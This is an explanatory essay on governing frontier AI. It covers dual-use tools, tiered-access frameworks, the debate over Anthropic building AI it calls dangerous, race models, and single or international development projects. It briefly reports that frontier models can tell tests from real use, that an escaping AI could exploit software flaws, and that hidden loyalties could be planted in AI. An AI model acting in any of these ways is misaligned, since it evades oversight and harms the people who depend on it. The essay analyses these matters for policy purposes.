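|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability finder | Down if repairs come first, otherwise up | Mixed: developers could secure their systems, but an escaping AI could find a way out | Up if armies stockpile flaws | Up if one group has it alone |
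| Vaccine-design tool | Down, unless it also helps people design pathogens | Little effect | Little effect, or up if one side could vaccinate itself in secret | Little effect |
| Interpretability method | Mixed: it could help developers spot misuse, or help users strip safeguards | Down, unless it makes developers overconfident | Down if it helps inspectors check an agreement | Mixed: auditors could find hidden loyalties, but a ruler could make AI more obedient |
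| Automated AI research | Up | Down if safety research gets ahead, otherwise up | Up | Up |
| Forecasting or negotiation aid | Little effect | Down if it helps developers agree to slow down | Down, unless one side has a much better one | Up if a small group uses it against everyone else |

The vaccine tool comes closest to being clearly safe, but a model that predicts how a virus could escape immunity might help an attacker as well as a vaccine designer.

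Interpretability research aims to understand models, but it can also help people disable safeguards by showing where they sit inside a model. Tse and colleagues mention attacks that undo unlearning by editing particular patterns of activity inside a model. As with other safety work, a method that makes models more reliable may also bring stronger ones to market sooner.

People disagree most about automated AI research. Forethought argues that automating safety research early enough could turn a seemingly impossible task into a matter of buying enough computing. But a system that can design and run safety experiments can probably also run experiments that make models more capable, and companies have strong commercial reasons to prefer the capability experiments. The effect therefore depends on how a few companies allocate their computing. This is why the table shows automated AI research increasing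 the other three risks even if it makes loss of control less likely.

Forethought admits that the tools it favors could do harm. Better coordination might help a small group gain and keep power. Tools for making binding commitments could let people extort others with credible threats, or lock in choices before anyone is wise enough to make them.

### Matching access to what a model can do

If developers can't separate a model's useful abilities from its dangerous ones, they can still decide who gets access to the model. Two proposals from late 2026 would restrict access more as measured danger rises. Toh and Jain sort all AI systems into three tiers, while Tse and colleagues define three zones for models that a developer is considering releasing openly.

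| Level | Who gets access | What puts a model there |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, learning | Anyone, even anonymously, with open weights | Deliberately limited abilities |
| Tier 2, exploration | Registered users, with stricter checks for stronger models | Substantial abilities below the frontier |
| Tier 3, frontier | Approved organizations, with their use recorded and no public weights | Abilities at or near the frontier, high autonomy, or use in a dangerous field |
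| Green zone | Anyone, with open weights | Acceptable risk even after users modify the model |
| Yellow zone | Staged release, approved users or the developer's own servers | Tolerable risk only with extra safeguards |
| Red zone | Nobody outside, until a new assessment | An unacceptable danger, such as serious help with biological weapons |

Toh and Jain assess a system's capability, its autonomy, the field where people will use it, and its purpose and demonstrated safety. They assign the system the highest tier that any of these indicates. Suppose a company offers a tutor for schools. Its purpose would put it in Tier 1 and its test scores in Tier 2, but it can act on outside systems for long periods without supervision, which would put it in Tier 3. The tutor goes into Tier 3, because a harmless purpose can't lower the tier.

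This rule errs on the side of caution. If each of the four assessments has an independent 10% chance of rating a harmless system too high, about 34% of harmless systems will end up in too high a tier (1 − 0.9⁴). But the rule doesn't help if the one assessment that should have caught a dangerous system misses it.

The amount of computing used in training gives a first indication of capability. Tests of dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, should then largely determine whether a system belongs in Tier 2 or Tier 3. If a developer hasn't shown that its safeguards survive hostile retraining, the system gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or moves up a tier until the developer provides that evidence. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers and audit the developers' evidence. The tiers govern use, but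 Toh and Jain would also limit building by setting a ceiling on capability that no system should exceed.

Tse and colleagues argue that the right zone for a model depends on society as well as on the model. They consider the conditions in which people will run the model, who might misuse it, and the most dangerous things a well-resourced attacker could get it to do, and weigh these against society's ability to withstand the harm. The same model could therefore move from the yellow zone this year to the green zone next year if software maintainers repair enough flaws or DNA suppliers begin screening every order.

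Developers following this framework would test a maliciously retrained version of the model before release, as OpenAI did in 2025, and repeat the affected tests after any important change to the training data, the design or the tools the model can use. A model stronger than the best closed ones would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below the frontier would need only simple checks. The developer mostly makes the decision, with help from internal committees and auditors. If a model is found after release to belong in the red zone, the framework can only recommend measures for everyone else to take, since the weights are already public.

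### Tests, copies and gatekeepers

Both proposals depend on tests that Toh and Jain call young. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that reviewers may overestimate how durable a safeguard is. Simple measures can also go out of date quickly. Buterin cites a California bill that covered models costing over $100 million to train. Shortly afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million.

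Even perfect tests couldn't stop somebody else from publishing a similar model. Toh and Jain accept that weights will leak and that some developers will publish regardless, so they promise only to make the spread of frontier models less frequent and more expensive. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly argues that closed weights may delay the long-term outcome but won't change it, and that engineers should design systems to stay secure when attackers have the same AI. Cryptographers already work this way, assuming that attackers know the algorithm. If the firm is right, tiered access is worth about as much as the defensive work that people finish during the delay.

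Anyone who decides which uses of AI to allow may have a stake in the decision. A rich company can pay for compulsory testing more easily than a small open-source team can. Anthropic's proposal for mandatory tests would exempt smaller developers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers that the right structure but doesn't think AI companies should set the thresholds alone. A developer of open models would be just as poor a judge of whether its own release belonged in the green zone. Governments would have a conflict of interest too. Buterin expects them to exempt their own militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe involving superintelligence.

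Restrictions can also hinder approved users. Mishcon de Reya reports that commercial AI services regularly refuse security work even when the tester has a contract and written permission, and that running open-weight models locally is currently the only reliable way to use AI for this work. The firm still prefers tiered access with real accountability, provided that trusted professionals can get the abilities they need. The terms would be difficult to set for a model like Mythos Preview, because a tier that keeps its hacking abilities from criminals also keeps its coding abilities from ordinary programmers, unless the developer can offer them a version with safeguards that work.

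### One tool, three recipients

Whether an advance increases or reduces danger can depend on who has it and when. Suppose a new tool can find 100 serious flaws in widely used software, and maintainers can repair 20 a month. A rough measure of the danger is the number of unrepaired flaws available to attackers at the start of each month, summed over all months.

| Who gets the tool | Unrepaired flaws, added up by month |
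|---|---|
| Defenders, three months before everyone else | 40 + 20 = 60 |
| Everyone at once | 100 + 80 + 60 + 40 + 20 = 300 |
| One government, which keeps the flaws secret for a year before the tool leaks | 1,200 for the government, then 300 for everyone else |

Giving the tool to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, cuts the total by four-fifths, assuming the defenders include the people who maintain the vulnerable software and nobody passes the tool on. Releasing it to everyone would be much less dangerous if repairs were faster. If maintainers could fix all 100 flaws within a month, the total would be 100 instead of 300. Such a release would be reckless today, but with faster repairs it might be reasonable in a few years.

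The government's 1,200 pose a different kind of danger. For a year, criminals and terrorists can't use the tool, so misuse by small groups is less likely than if everyone had it. But the government can spy on its opponents, disable a rival's power grid, or break into a company that holds the weights of a more dangerous model. If the government instead reported each flaw to the maintainers immediately, and no one else had the tool for three months, the total would be 60, the same as for defenders.

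Bostrom wrote in a 2002 paper that an advance helping attack and defense equally makes no difference to security unless responsible countries make it, in which case their lead over potential enemies is an advantage. Applying this rule requires deciding which countries are responsible, and each rival government would name its own country. A country that saw a rival make such an advance might rush to match it, or attack before the rival could use it.

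## May one developer build what it says others should not?

Several founders of AI companies have warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, yet they are trying to build it because they expect somebody less careful to do so otherwise. They are claiming a moral exemption that allows one developer to build what others should not. No government has granted it, and each company decides for itself whether it qualifies.

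### Anthropic's "calculated bet"

Anthropic is the clearest case. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021 after a dispute with the company's executives and said they would put safety first. They hoped to start a "race to the top", in which a careful company does well enough that its rivals copy its precautions.

Anthropic describes its strategy as "a calculated bet" in an early version of the constitution it uses to train its Claude models, which the Hacker News user kouteiheika quoted in December 2025. If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic wants safety-focused developers at the frontier rather than leaving it to others. It kept this argument in the constitution it published in January 2026, where it also concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

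The argument depends heavily on the premise that powerful AI is coming "regardless". If it would arrive just as soon without Anthropic, the company's involvement adds only its own care. If Anthropic helps to bring it about sooner, the company has to count that as a harm.

The 2023 version of Anthropic's scaling policy committed the company to pause training if its models outgrew its safety measures. The February 2026 version requires Anthropic to delay development and release only while it is ahead of its rivals and lacks a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If Anthropic is level with its rivals, the policy doesn't require it to pause alone. This is consistent with the bet, since a careless rival could overtake Anthropic during a pause, but it also means that the commitment weakens as rivals catch up.

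OpenAI began with a similar rationale, as Altman's 2015 email to Musk about Google shows. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first. By 2021, Anthropic's founders had decided that OpenAI itself needed a more careful competitor.

### Fifteen percent or thirty

People argued about this in 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin wrote that nobody at Anthropic had a credible plan for controlling a model much more capable than people. He thought a company shouldn't keep releasing stronger models when its chief executive put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more.

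One commenter sketched a defense of Anthropic building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most things a person can. Suppose somebody at Anthropic puts the chance of doom at 15% if Anthropic builds AGI first and 30% if another company does. Building it might then be the safer choice, although the commenter wasn't sure. Another participant saw "no principle" that would allow Anthropic to build such a dangerous technology but forbid everyone else, and wanted no company to build it.

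Comparing 15% with 30% ignores that Anthropic might not be first and that its joining the race might make it more dangerous for everyone. To illustrate, let q be the chance that Anthropic is first if it joins, and let s be the number of percentage points that its joining adds to the risk, for instance by hurrying its rivals. If it stays out, the risk is 30%. If it joins, the risk in percent is 15q + 30(1 − q) + s = 30 − 15q + s, so joining helps only if s is less than 15q. With a one-in-four chance of being first, joining must add less than 3.75 points to reduce the risk. If it adds two points, the total falls to 28.25%, but if it adds five, the total rises to 31.25%.

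| Chance of being first | Most that joining may add if Anthropic is 15 points safer | Most that joining may add if it is 5 points safer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 25% | 3.75 points | 1.25 points |
| 50% | 7.5 points | 2.5 points |

The right-hand column matters because the 15-point advantage is a guess. A participant in the forum discussion *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* argued that if AI is very hard to control, Anthropic's systems are as likely to kill everyone as anybody else's. They also thought that staying at the front forces careful people to make nearly all the same decisions as careless people. If either argument is right, the advantage could be close to zero, and joining would then do harm however small s was.

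Being first to build AGI doesn't stop others from building it later, either. Suppose the later systems carry a 30% risk of their own, whoever came first. The total risk is then 40.5% if Anthropic is first and its own launch still carries a 15% risk (1 − 0.85 × 0.7), and 51% if another company is first (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). Anthropic being first now lowers the total risk by 10.5 points instead of 15, and with a one-in-four chance of being first, joining may lower it by only about 2.6 points.

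Defenders of Anthropic answer that the first developer could influence what people use AGI for and what rules they expect others to follow. If that cut the later risk from 30% to 10%, the total risk with Anthropic first would be 23.5%, and joining could add almost seven points and still be worthwhile. The result therefore depends heavily on what the first developer does next, because a company that builds AGI safely but can't do anything about the next developer's system achieves little more than it would by shutting down.

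Nobody can measure q or s well enough to trust a narrow margin. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after three years on its safety teams, suggests in *Principles for the AGI Race* that someone who imposes a serious risk on others should expect benefits perhaps ten times as large as the harms. By that standard, a developer with a one-in-four chance of being first could add less than 0.4 points of risk, a limit that is very hard for a company to meet if it trains frontier models and sells them to millions of people.

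### A rule against endangering everyone

The calculation assumes that a developer may trade one risk of killing everyone against another. A critic who helps run LessWrong rejected that assumption, arguing that building a doomsday machine is wrong even if the builder has reason to think it is a little safer than the next one. Suppose an assassin plans to kill two people and offers to spare one if you kill the other. You would still be a murderer if you accepted.

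The critic cared about consequences but argued that people foresee them badly, so they do better over time by keeping to simple rules than by making clever exceptions. The critic's example was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. Bankman-Fried might regret particular deals, but the obvious place to have stopped was before taking customers' deposits.

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected to the comparison with murder because the victim lives if you don't kill them, whereas if Anthropic doesn't build AGI, another company may build it and everybody may die anyway. Nanda preferred to compare Anthropic to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient with a deadly illness. The critic replied that surgeons need the patient's consent, and that knowing several people plan to murder Bob doesn't entitle you to attempt it yourself in a way that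 is less likely to work.

They also disagreed about nuclear weapons. Nanda thought that countries should pursue mutual disarmament but shouldn't disarm alone, which suggests that taking part in something terrible can be better than abstaining. The critic was less sure, arguing that disarming alone might be right if nuclear winter really threatened human survival, and that a country that kept its weapons should at least campaign openly for everyone to give them up.

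The murder analogy is imperfect. Refusing to commit a murder has little downside partly because the police may stop other murderers, whereas no authority can currently stop every AI developer. But the surgeon analogy assumes that the patient is already dying, which here means that somebody will build AGI whatever Anthropic does. The critic compared people who are certain of that to a general who says war is inevitable and so never accepts responsibility for starting one. Each company can cite the others as proof that AGI is coming.

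The critic said that building might be merely "morally murky" if a developer loudly announced that it was building a potential doomsday machine, asked the public to shut down the whole industry, and lobbied hard for that to happen. Another commenter said this would be a little like asking for consent. Nanda thought it reasonable to expect Anthropic to act in ways that would leave everybody much better off if all developers did the same. Continuing to build while rivals do so could conceivably meet that standard, but only if the company is working seriously to make all of them stop.

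### Every company is the careful one

Distrust of rivals led to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and later helped lead Musk to start xAI. An April Fools' post, *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, proposes doing the same again as if it were a new idea. It urges Anthropic's most careful staff to leave and found a safer company, which would need some "wiggle room" in its safety commitments to stay competitive. The company would have a non-profit board with the power to dismiss its chief executive, much as OpenAI had.

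Developers who each expect to reduce risk by joining the race can together increase it. Suppose three groups each believe that existential risk would be 15 percentage points lower if they were first than if a rival were, that they have a one-in-four chance of being first, and that joining adds three points of risk. Each expects to lower the total risk by 0.75 points. If all three join and are no safer than anyone else, they raise it by nine points, from 30% to 39%. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, because the groups that join will tend to be those that rate their own safety most highly.

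That judgment is harder to trust when the developer stands to profit from it. One LessWrong commenter imagined trying to save a friend from three competent hitmen by hiring a fourth with terrible aim, hoping the noise would frighten the others away. Another replied that AI companies are in the same position, except that they get unlimited gold if the friend survives. The second commenter added that in real life, people in this situation should go to the police.

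Self-interest doesn't prove that the developers are insincere. A commenter who defended Anthropic pointed out that an extra dollar is worthless to someone if misaligned AI kills everyone. One Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable has said that the work lowers existential risk on balance, but put the chance that it is a horrible mistake at around 25%. People can hold such views honestly and still be wrong in a way that benefits them financially. Samin says dozens of people who work on capabilities at Anthropic would refuse the same job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If so, the exemption also helps the company recruit, whether or not the argument for it is sound.

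Most of the people at risk have no say in these decisions, and many have never used an AI model. One participant in the LessWrong exchange predicted worldwide riots if the public fully understood that companies were taking a double-digit chance of killing everyone. The participant thought few people would be reassured to hear that other companies were already putting their lives at risk. Another participant doubted the prediction because the inventors of nuclear weapons also created some risk of extinction and did not face such riots.

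However, the size of the protests wouldn't settle whether people had consented. As a more practical alternative to a world vote, Saunders proposes that a developer seek the broadest legitimate authority circumstances allow, and at least involve people with neither money nor power at stake. He doesn't accept secrecy as a general excuse for leaving them out, because a developer can often ask them about hypothetical cases in advance without revealing its plans.

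### What Anthropic gained at the frontier

Anthropic's defenders argue that being at the frontier lets it do safety research on the strongest models, set norms that rivals copy, and influence the law.

The research benefit is plausible if, as Christiano expects, researchers learn most from models that are close to being dangerous. Revenue from strong models also pays for the research. One commenter on Samin's posts used rough figures of $200 billion for worldwide spending on capabilities and $0.1 billion for safety. A company that raised these to $210 billion and $1 billion would increase capability spending by 5% and safety spending tenfold. The commenter thought it very unlikely that humanity would survive at the lower spending levels but die at the higher ones.

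The weakness is that the extra $10 billion might have an effect out of proportion to its size, because a company that overtakes the leader can alarm its rivals into spending far more than it does. Participants in *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* raised this worry in 2024, noting that rivals would react to the perception that Anthropic was ahead even if its lead was small.

Critics say the acceleration began before Anthropic existed. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Dario Amodei argued at OpenAI in 2019 that the company should enlarge its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so that it would have time to make them safe. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Several future founders of Anthropic worked on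 GPT-3 and on the "scaling laws", which describe how models improve with more data, computing and size. They published papers on both in 2020, and rivals learned from them that larger models were worth the money. DeepMind then put more resources into language models.

This is why some critics describe Anthropic's founders as moderate accelerationists. The usual defense is that others would have built large models soon anyway. Hao's reporting somewhat weakens that defense, because Google's leaders declined to pool the company's computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them in late 2022, and Chinese companies also waited for proof that such models could make money. Any estimate of how long they would otherwise have waited is a guess.

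The criticism also applies more strongly to what Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI than to what they did after leaving. In its early years, Anthropic planned not to release models that advanced the frontier, though it later dropped this plan. Being at the frontier also let it withhold Mythos Preview in 2026, which an outsider could not have done.

Anthropic's record on norms is mixed. It published its first scaling policy in September 2023, and OpenAI drafted a similar framework within months. Saunders, who was at OpenAI then, recalls that the first draft didn't rule out releasing a model at the "Critical" level, which covered dangers such as help in creating a pathogen that could kill millions. He and others objected, and OpenAI committed not to release such a model unless it could reduce the risk. But its chief executive kept the power to make the main decision, and many or all of those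 who had objected later left. So rivals may copy the form of a safety policy much more readily than the parts that could stop them.

Anthropic can also rewrite its own promises. In May 2025 it narrowed the group of employees its security standard required it to protect model weights from, and days later it announced that it had met the standard. It called the change minor. In 2026 it made a more significant change, to its pause commitment.

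### Rules that would bind Anthropic too

Influence on law could be the most important benefit of building frontier AI, because a law can bind a developer's rivals as well. How the developer uses that influence is also the best test of its sincerity. If it builds only because others would build more dangerously, it should welcome a rule that stops everyone, including itself.

| Measure | What it would do | Anthropic's position |
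|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Require safety plans and let the state sue before any harm occurred | Opposed enforcement before harm, then gave an amended bill lukewarm support |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Require safety plans and prompt reports of incidents | Criticized it as unclear and too burdensome |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Endorsed it |
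| Mandatory testing of capable models (2026) | Require tests of open and closed models alike | Proposed it |

The dispute over the RAISE Act did the most damage to Anthropic's reputation among people who worry about existential risk. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that the bill could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations and was a real risk to smaller companies. The bill's author, Alex Bores, replied that courts reserve the largest fines for severe violations, and that the bill covered only companies spending more than $100 million on computing for a final training run. Bores clearly had the stronger argument about small companies. Clark also objected to the requirement to report incidents within 72 hours, which Bores said was already the rule for cyberattacks on financial firms.

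Samin goes further and says that Anthropic's representatives privately argued against making scaling policies compulsory. He says he can't give details without exposing his source, so outsiders can't check this. His later posts also contain evidence in Anthropic's favor. When Bores ran for office, a political group linked to Anthropic spent about $0.5 million supporting him, while one linked to OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $2 million against him. Anthropic had criticized a bill Bores wrote, and a company that simply wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to pay to help elect him.

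By 2026 Anthropic was moving closer to what the exemption requires. In its January constitution, the company supported efforts to pace frontier development so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In July, some of its employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking for the tools to slow down. But that is weaker than a company asking for a halt. Mandatory testing, too, would stop a model only if somebody had the authority to act on a bad result.

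If Anthropic accepted the illustrative numbers, it would have a strong reason to lobby for an enforced worldwide halt. With a one-in-four chance of being first and two points of added risk, joining the race cuts the total risk by only 1.75 points, from 30% to 28.25%. If a halt would bring the risk down to 5%, lobbying that made it ten percentage points more likely would cut the expected risk by about 2.3 points, more than joining does. Defenders can answer that Anthropic needs to do both, because governments listen to it on account of its place at the frontier. That answer is fair only if Anthropic does lobby for a halt while it builds.

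It is harder to argue that a developer has a duty to stop alone. Doing so would remove one competitor and some skilled engineers from the race, and a company that gave up billions of dollars because its product might kill everyone would get a lot of attention. But it would also leave the race to people who aren't persuaded by such arguments. One LessWrong participant guessed that AGI would come five to ten years later if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped. That guess looks optimistic now that Kimi K3 has come close to the leading US models. A lone pause would probably do the most good if Anthropic first published evidence, checked by outsiders, that neither it nor its rivals could make the next model safe.

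A developer that sincerely exempts itself should also say what would end the exemption. Saunders recommends that anyone in a race write down in advance what would make them stop, check how close their rivals really are, and try to negotiate even if they expect to fail. He has in mind the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who joined the Manhattan Project because he feared Hitler would get an atomic bomb, and resigned when it became clear that he wouldn't. The project continued without him. Anthropic's 2026 policy includes a condition for slowing down, but it applies only while the company is ahead. The policy doesn't commit the company to stop if its rivals agree to stop too, even though the company's whole case for building rests on the belief that they won't.

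## Would one authorised developer be safer than several?

AI companies now decide for themselves whether they are careful enough to build frontier AI. Governments could instead make that decision by law, licensing one project to build the most powerful systems and barring everyone else. The licence might go to a favoured company, a national project or an international body.

A government could set up a favoured company quickly and take it over if necessary. But Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that corporate boards weren't designed to govern political power, and that a chief executive whose company had built superintelligence might ignore the board. A national project would answer to a government, but the same few officials would control both the army and the strongest AI. In an international body, several governments could restrain one another, though decisions would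 probably be slower. It could also bar other developers in every member country, whereas an American licence wouldn't bind a Chinese company.

### From atomic bombs to MAGIC

The best-known precedent is the Baruch Plan. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic activity dangerous to world security, and license and inspect the rest. Only the authority would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives, and no country would be able to veto the punishment of violators.

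The United States offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it got no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The American timetable would have left the United States as the only nuclear power during the transition, while the Soviet one would have required it to disarm before anyone could check that other countries weren't building bombs. A country that leads in AI would face much the same problem of who gives up what first.

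Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the clearest version for AI in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Member countries would ban training runs above a computing limit (the paper suggests 10²⁴ operations), except at one secure international facility. Governments would require cloud companies to block larger runs. They would also verify one another's enforcement and restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out. Developers of narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging, could continue their work.

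MAGIC's researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best at the time, and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Akash Wasil argue that a global cap on computing would let the consortium do this work without getting caught in a race.

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single center might produce safety ideas more slowly than many independent groups, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They don't address whether governments would agree to either arrangement. Staff would work in separate compartments, off the internet, under non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison. This secrecy would make theft harder, but it would also make it harder for a worried researcher to warn anyone. They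 explain how members would check one another's data centers, but not who would check MAGIC itself.

### A model of the race

The main theoretical argument for having fewer developers comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

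A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the cut raises the risk of disaster by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens when s × e/µ = 1/n. That gives s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

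The paper gives similar formulas for teams that know more. The table uses all three formulas with µ = 1, where the largest possible gap in skill counts for as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Every team knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
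| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More hostility raises the risk here, and more teams usually do too. The risk also rises when teams know their own or their rivals' skill, because a team that knows it is weak will cut its precautions, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will do the same to stay ahead. But if µ is 5, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own skill, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to cut its precautions.

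The model assumes that a monopoly is safe, so it can't show that one is. In the model, a team without rivals has no reason to cut precautions, and full precautions always work. A real monopolist could make a mistake, or hurry because its government wanted results. The model also ends when one team wins, so it doesn't cover what happens if someone builds a second AI or steals the first, or how the winner uses its power.

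Armstrong and colleagues note that they also gave every pair of teams the same enmity, but a real merger could change it. In the first column the risk depends on e × n, the enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so four companies with an enmity of 0.5 face the same 50% risk as two national projects with an enmity of 1. Merging the four companies into two national projects would not reduce the risk if it doubled the enmity.

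### One Western project

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson found it very unclear whether such a merger would be good or bad, but guessed that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power.

A single project would end commercial racing within the West, though its own teams might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could curb much of the racing between companies without a merger. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

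Merging American developers into one could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling their chips might lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to pause. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, four equal companies that combined their chips would jump a year ahead. But China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it harder to pause.

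A merged project would have fewer systems to protect from theft and more help from intelligence agencies, but it would also be a more tempting target. Hadshar and Davidson expect it to protect model weights better against ordinary criminals than against China, which would have the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

Their main worry is that a single project would concentrate power. With no Western rival, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to discover hidden loyalties in the project's AI, which would make a coup easier. The project would also have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would be weaker by comparison. A government could order it to share access, but Forethought points out that a policy is easier to reverse than competitive pressure.

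Someone who fears loss of control more than dictatorship can reply that every extra project adds another chance of a fatal mistake. If four projects each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of their AI, the chance that at least one does is about 19%. A single merged project would be safer in this respect unless it were almost four times as likely to lose control as each of the four. The difference would shrink if all four used similar methods and so tended to fail together.

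A merger might also slow AI development. Hadshar and Davidson list bureaucracy and lost innovation as threats to the American lead, but someone who wants more time before superintelligence would welcome the delay, as long as China couldn't use it to overtake the United States. The strength of the Chinese model Kimi K3 makes that condition look less likely to hold.

The conclusion also depends on how likely an AI takeover is. Hadshar and Davidson put it below 10%, and say they haven't modeled the trade-off against dictatorship. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a merger cuts takeover risk by a fifth but adds four percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship. If takeover risk starts at 10%, the merger reduces it by two points and does harm on balance. If it starts at 50%, the merger reduces it by ten points and is worthwhile.

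Hadshar and Davidson would rather improve whichever arrangement comes about than push for a merger. If there is a single project, it could be limited to initial training and safety tests, and required to give several companies access to models nearly as good as its best. If several projects continue, each could be required to get a central body's approval before training a much stronger model.

### Who would hold the votes?

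Later proposals are more specific about control than MAGIC was. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* bases its project on Intelsat, the international satellite organization. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later as an investor. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and companies. The partnership would begin with a pilot and later absorb the remaining projects.

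| Design | Who would control it | What it could build | How outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Its member countries, with no voting shares set | Advanced AI, starting with safer versions of existing models | Members would check one another's data centers, but the paper names no inspector for MAGIC |
| Forethought's project | Its members, with 52% of the votes for the United States | AGI, and then superintelligence | Every founding government could shut down its data centers |
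| Belfield's partnership | The United States, with its allies and companies | Frontier models, at secured sites | An international agency would monitor each country's rules and inspect data centers |

Under Forethought's voting rules, the United States could take ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as choosing the company that does the work, deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. The other members together have 48%, so they could not pass these without the United States. The proposal also calls for six of the nine founders to agree, but the draft treaty leaves this out. Without that requirement, the United States would need less than 15% of the total votes from other members, and it might get them from later investors instead of its founding partners.

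The kill switches are a stronger check because they don't depend on votes, but Forethought admits that the United States might not accept them. Alternatively, each founder could own a share of the chips and be able to destroy that share. Either way, the founders would need to know what was happening inside the project early enough to act.

The draft treaty would lapse five years after the project built AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. But Forethought also argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, if its AI improved so fast that it could disarm every other country. The expiry date would help only if someone else were still strong enough to enforce it. The international proposal's author has since become more hesitant about it, partly because such a leap now seems less likely.

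Belfield relies on the chip supply to make countries cooperate. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while the goods that nuclear suppliers control have between six and 59 manufacturers each. A country that refused inspections could therefore lose its supply of chips. But Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last stage, so China would have to accept an American-led project's advantage before it had any say in the project. The Soviet Union rejected a similar order of events in 1946.

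All three designs also depend on measuring computing, which is getting less reliable. Forethought's draft would require approval for training runs above 10²⁷ operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. Companies outside the project could legally keep building such models until its members lowered the limit, as the draft allows.

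### The same rules for everyone

Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine in March 2023 for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exemptions, even for governments and armies. He wanted it enforced with military force against data centers used to violate it. Compliance would be easier to check than under a monopoly, because any large training run would be a violation. Countries would also not have to trust a rival's project, but they would give up whatever that project might have discovered about safety.

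The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* asks only for an international effort, with US support, to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. Its 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and Kaplan, say that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, or say who would decide when to slow down.

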